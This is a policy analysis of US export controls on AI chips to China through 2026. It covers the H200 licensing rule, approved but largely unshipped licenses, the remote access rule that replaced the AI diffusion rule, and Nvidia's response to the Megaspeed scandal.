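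Nextgov/FCW gave critics much more space this time. Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025) opens with the opposition and describes a letter from twenty national security experts, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities." An Nvidia spokesperson told the outlet that such criticism was "misguided" and conflicted with Trump's AI Action Plan. But the passage the outlet quotes from the plan calls for both American leadership in chips and keeping American inventions from adversaries, so either side could have cited it.

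The story's background also wrongly gives the diffusion rule as an example of the restrictions Nvidia designed the H20 to satisfy. The chip went on sale in 2024, according to *Market Opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs Following a White House Meeting*, and BIS released the diffusion rule in January 2025.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued most bluntly for selling chips to China. He wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, so that Chinese developers would keep buying American chips and "get addicted to the American technology stack." John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, also thought officials should compare export chips with what Chinese firms could make, rather than with the best American chips. But he argued against selling, because any chip good enough to tempt Chinese buyers would have to be better than what they already had.

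### The H200 and its conditions

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. This was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales. The H200's processing score is about 15,800, the same as the H100's and nearly seven times the H20's, and its memory is faster than either chip's.

BIS put the decision into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which it announced on January 13. The rule moved applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as an example, scores about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the performance limit just above it. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000,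 remained far above that limit.

To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter had to meet several conditions:

- It could send China and Macau no more than half as many units of a chip as it had shipped to customers in the United States.
- It had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States had to test samples from each shipment there.
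- The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, and the exporter had to name any remote users in China, Russia and six other places, or with a parent company there.

Read literally, the volume limit would exclude any chip that a company sells only in China, because the limit is half of the chip's American sales, which would be zero. This reversed the incentive to design chips specifically for China, which had produced the A800 and H20. The easier review also applied only to exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments from other countries still faced a presumption of denial, so a chip made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States on its way to China to qualify for the easier review.

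Nextgov/FCW covered the rule by reporting on a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing held the next day. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) takes its list of conditions from BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), which omits the volume limit. The limit was the easiest condition to check because it depends on American sales figures rather than on what happens inside China.

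Opinions at the hearing did not split strictly by party. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, warned that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell there freely, but he defended the rule, saying BIS would not approve chips for military users. His Republican colleague Bill Huizenga liked the plan as long as BIS enforced it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, called the policy a strategic mistake and cited a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

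The critics' best argument was that the ban on military use would be hard to enforce. Jim Costa, a California Democrat, said the ban "rings hollow" in a country whose policy is to merge civilian and military technology, and Pottinger told the committee that it would be nearly impossible to enforce. The diffusion rule had required audits and physical security even for data centers in friendly countries, while in China BIS would depend largely on promises from the exporter and the buyer.

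Supporters could answer that refusing the H200 would not have left the Chinese military without chips. It had tried to buy Nvidia processors before and after the controls began, and it also ran a growing share of Huawei's, according to a New York Times report that FDD summarized in June 2026. Burnham read the same report as proof that Huawei's chips were not good enough. He has a point, since a buyer content with Huawei would not bother to smuggle chips, but a few thousand smuggled chips are a much smaller problem than several hundred thousand licensed ones.

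### Licensed, but mostly not shipped

On November 19, 2026, Mast released license records for Nvidia and AMD chips, making public how BIS had used its discretion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the export control law. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868, or about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

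AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. If they were all H200s, Tencent's share was three times the total that the diffusion rule would by default have allowed Poland's licensed buyers over three years.

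The committee said all four companies were on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Their presence on the list does not necessarily breach the assurance Mast had given in January. Inquisitr noted that some of the buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. The list is also separate from the military-user test in the export rules, so a company can be on the list and still pass the test.

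Few of these chips seem to have reached China. David Peters, a Commerce enforcement official, told Mast's committee on February 24 that Nvidia had sold no H200s there yet, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* reported that Nvidia had still sold none in the spring, although about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy up to 75,000 each. Kessler said in July that few had shipped. The records Mast released are labeled "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

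Lutnick said that Beijing was blocking the purchases to protect its own chip industry and avoid depending on the United States. In January, on the day of the House hearing, Reuters had already reported that Chinese customs authorities were telling agents that the H200 was not permitted into the country. Lutnick's plan to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology needed Beijing's cooperation, and his stated aim gave Chinese officials good reason to withhold it.

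## The remote access rule and the Nvidia inquiry, November and December 2026

Chinese companies could use Nvidia's best chips without importing them, by renting time on chips that another company owned in, say, Malaysia. US export rules required no license for the rental. BIS restricted this practice in an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, and repealed the AI diffusion rule in the same document. It announced the new rule days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal involving a data center company suspected of renting chips to Chinese customers.

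### The "first policy response"

Huang stepped down on November 12. He had acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and Nvidia customer, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), which cites The Hill. US policymakers are examining whether Alice Huang is a Chinese government asset, according to Johnson's CyberScoop article *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The article also cites reports that she helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed is separately suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to its chips, according to McQue's NPR story *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

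Megaspeed would have broken the law by sending the chips to China without a license, but probably not by renting them out from Singapore before November 19, provided that it had no Chinese parent company. House Democrats have asked for records on whether officials mishandled the diversion investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

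In the summary line of Dille's November 16 story, Nextgov/FCW called the rule "the first policy response to the scandal involving former Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang." The order of events is right, but officials had started on the rule before Huang resigned. On November 12, the day he stepped down, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was already finishing it. At 132 pages, the document is also too long to have been written over a weekend. The scandal may well have sped up its release, since The Information noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

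### How BIS reached rented chips

BIS, which regulates exports, had long held that renting out computing power was not an export. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer who logs in to a remote computer gets the results of a calculation but not the chip.

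The new rule mostly leaves that position alone and puts the license requirement on the chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a license if it knows that an advanced chip is going to a data center that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A company counts as Chinese if either its headquarters or its ultimate parent is in China. (The rule text refers to "super intelligence" rather than artificial intelligence, because an executive order had changed the official term.)

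The rule can apply to data centers anywhere in the world, but it is aimed at those outside the embargoed countries that have customers from those countries. Johnson's story instead places the covered data centers in the embargoed countries.

BIS reviews these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to chips sold to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting permission to rent chips abroad than to own them there.

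"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster. An H100 scores 15,832, so a data center could supply a Chinese company with up to 757 of them and stay under the limit. At 40 percent of their full speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training at which the diffusion rule treated a model as advanced. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent frontier training at any single data center that stays under it.

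BIS anticipated that operators might split a large order between sites, so it adds up the computing power of "linked data centers," which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, which needs fast links between chips, but quite well for running finished models, because each site can answer its own users.

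The requirement also covers changes after the sale. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a license, even if they took no part in the original export.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online stores and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. It reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a large and fairly ordinary business, but it depends on how the customer uses the chips. The same processors can train a language model, and an outsider would have trouble telling the two uses apart from the size of the order.

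The rule took effect when the Federal Register published it, and the public has until January 19, 2027 to comment. Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 90 days from November 19, to get a license if they want to continue. Inquisitr mistook this grace period for the effective date of the whole rule. Morrison Foerster mentions a 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way.

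BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments with Chinese customers may cause more argument. Morrison Foerster calls them "significant but contestable." Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion would have good reason to contest any suggestion that they should have applied for licenses all along.

### Five countries and the chip factories

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." This requirement applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

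Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license, as long as someone reports the transaction to BIS. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia much as before, while a Malaysian, Japanese or German competitor has to apply. BIS presumably trusts American companies more and can punish them more easily. The exclusion also gives them a commercial advantage in some of the fastest-growing data center markets.

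Another change affects companies that design chips but pay others to make them. A foundry, such as TSMC or Samsung, and the packaging company that finishes the chip must both presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS reduced the number of ways to overcome that presumption when the designer comes from a place that needs a license for AI chips. Without this change, a Chinese company could set up a design firm in Singapore, describe its AI processor as something harmless and have a foreign factory make it.

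In the Korean newspaper article *US Closes "Fast Track" for AI Chips Routed Through Southeast Asia* (2026), Lee reported that BIS had sharply cut back a quick route through approved packaging companies, and that this could hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers. The route had helped manufacturers process orders from designers in third countries, and most of those designers are presumably law-abiding.

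### A data center in Malaysia

Suppose that a Malaysian company wants to buy 2,000 H100s in January 2027 and rent half of them to a Chinese AI developer.

The seller needs a license because the chips are going to Malaysia. The rental is a second reason to require one, because the developer's 1,000 chips have a combined score of about 15.8 million, which is over the limit of 12 million. If the developer rents only 700 chips, their combined score is about 11.1 million and the second reason no longer applies, but the seller still needs a license for Malaysia.

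The Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company can import the chips without the Malaysia license if the seller meets the reporting requirements. But it would still need permission to rent 1,000 H100s to the Chinese developer, because it gets no exemption from the remote access control. The American company would not need a license to serve a Chinese online store that used the chips only to recommend products, because the recommender exemption would apply.

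Finally, suppose that the Malaysian company has owned its chips since 2025 and has rented 1,000 of them to the Chinese developer ever since. It must get a license by February 17 or face restrictions on future exports. It could also limit the developer to 757 chips. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power they use for Chinese customers from the rest, which would make it easier to stay within a limit like this and to prove that they had.

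### What remained of the diffusion rule

The document repealed the diffusion rule, 18 months after BIS announced that it would. It removed the country caps, several license exceptions and the control on model weights.

BIS kept a few parts. According to Morrison Foerster, these include an exception for companies that manufacture advanced computing equipment and the worldwide reach of the rule on chips that foreign companies make with American technology.

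Both rules also address largely the same risk, that Chinese companies might use chip clusters in third countries or buy from them. The diffusion rule required licenses for exports to nearly the whole world and then exempted buyers that BIS trusted, while the new rule starts with the customers and countries that BIS distrusts.

| | AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Remote access rule, November 2026 |
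|---|---|---|
| Countries that need a license | All, with exceptions | Those covered before 2025, plus five more |
| Country caps | About 50,000 H100s each for the middle group | None |
| American companies building in Malaysia | Up to 7 percent of their own computing power, with validated status | No Malaysia license, but reporting |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Restricted mainly through conditions on exempt and validated buyers | License above 12,000,000 in total processing performance |
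| Unpublished model weights | License for the most advanced | No control |

The new design restricts friendly countries much less. A Polish cloud company can buy H100s without a license or a cap, as it could in 2024, but it will need a license to rent a large number of them to a Chinese company.

But BIS gave up the broader aim of keeping frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries. The new remote access control would not stop an Indian or Polish company from building a huge cluster and training its own frontier model. A list of five countries is also easier to evade than a worldwide requirement. If smugglers move to a sixth country, the Commerce Secretary can add it, but only after officials notice.

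### An unusual author

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

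BIS did not explain why it included this detail. It may have wanted to distance itself from the rule, or the White House may have wanted credit for taking over from an agency under criticism. BIS says others wrote the policy, but it still has to process the applications and investigate violations.

### Can BIS enforce it?

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes BIS for not giving country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five countries, not showing that new licenses would do more than better enforcement of the old ones, and leaving companies with a heavier compliance burden. The article also notes that a country can be a busy center for electronics or data centers without tolerating smuggling.

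The criticism about evidence is hard to dismiss. Singapore and Malaysia are plausible choices, given the Megaspeed investigation and the data centers being built in the region, but Brazil is far from there, and its inclusion needs more explanation than a general reference to risk. BIS may have intelligence that it cannot publish, but it could still have described the kind of evidence it used.

BIS could answer that licensing makes enforcement easier, because it lets the agency refuse a sale before the chips leave instead of tracing them afterward. It also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the export control system. These threats are serious for countries that trade as much with the United States as Singapore and Malaysia do. But a license requirement mainly stops honest sellers, and Chinese subsidiaries may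 have bought many Blackwell chips even though the sales required a license.

Remote access is even harder to police because a data center can take on a new tenant without a chip shipment that would leave customs records. That tenant may be a Singapore company with a parent company in Hangzhou. The seller is responsible only for what it "knows," although BIS expects sellers and operators to check their customers' ownership carefully.

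Data centers can probably afford those checks for the rental limit. Renting 758 H100s for a year would cost about $13 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, and a data center should be able to find out who owns a customer of that size. The destination licenses are a bigger burden, because a Malaysian or Brazilian operator needs them even if it has never had a Chinese customer.

The rule is also in some tension with the rest of the administration's policy. BIS has already cleared some Chinese companies to buy H200s and install them in China, but the same companies now need permission to rent 1,000 of those chips in Johor, Malaysia. It is odd to worry more about chips in Malaysia than about chips in China, although supporters could reply that the H200 sales came with conditions and that BIS will review the rentals case by case too.

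### Nvidia's own measures

On November 30, Nvidia announced stricter export compliance measures. Nextgov/FCW covered the announcement in Dille (2026), *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, and noted in the summary line that the "newly reinstated" Huang was due to testify before Congress that week. Nvidia's board had brought him back 11 days after he resigned. The hearings were due to begin the day after the announcement, according to ABC News' *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (2026).

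The most concrete measure applies to "neo-clouds," companies that buy chips to rent out computing power. Nvidia said it would require them to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of their users, according to Stepansky (2026), in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, an Al Jazeera report. The tool could help with the tenants that BIS cannot see. Location is less useful than identity, though, because the rule depends on where a customer's parent company is, and a Chinese company's engineers can log in from Singapore.

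Nvidia also promised to apply a Commerce Department licensing rule to data centers around the world that serve restricted countries. If that rule is the November one, Nvidia was largely promising to do what the law already required, since the remote access control applied worldwide.

Stepansky reported that the company would also support congressional efforts to limit chip transfers. BIS set aside the diffusion rule with an announcement, but limits written into law would be much harder to set aside.
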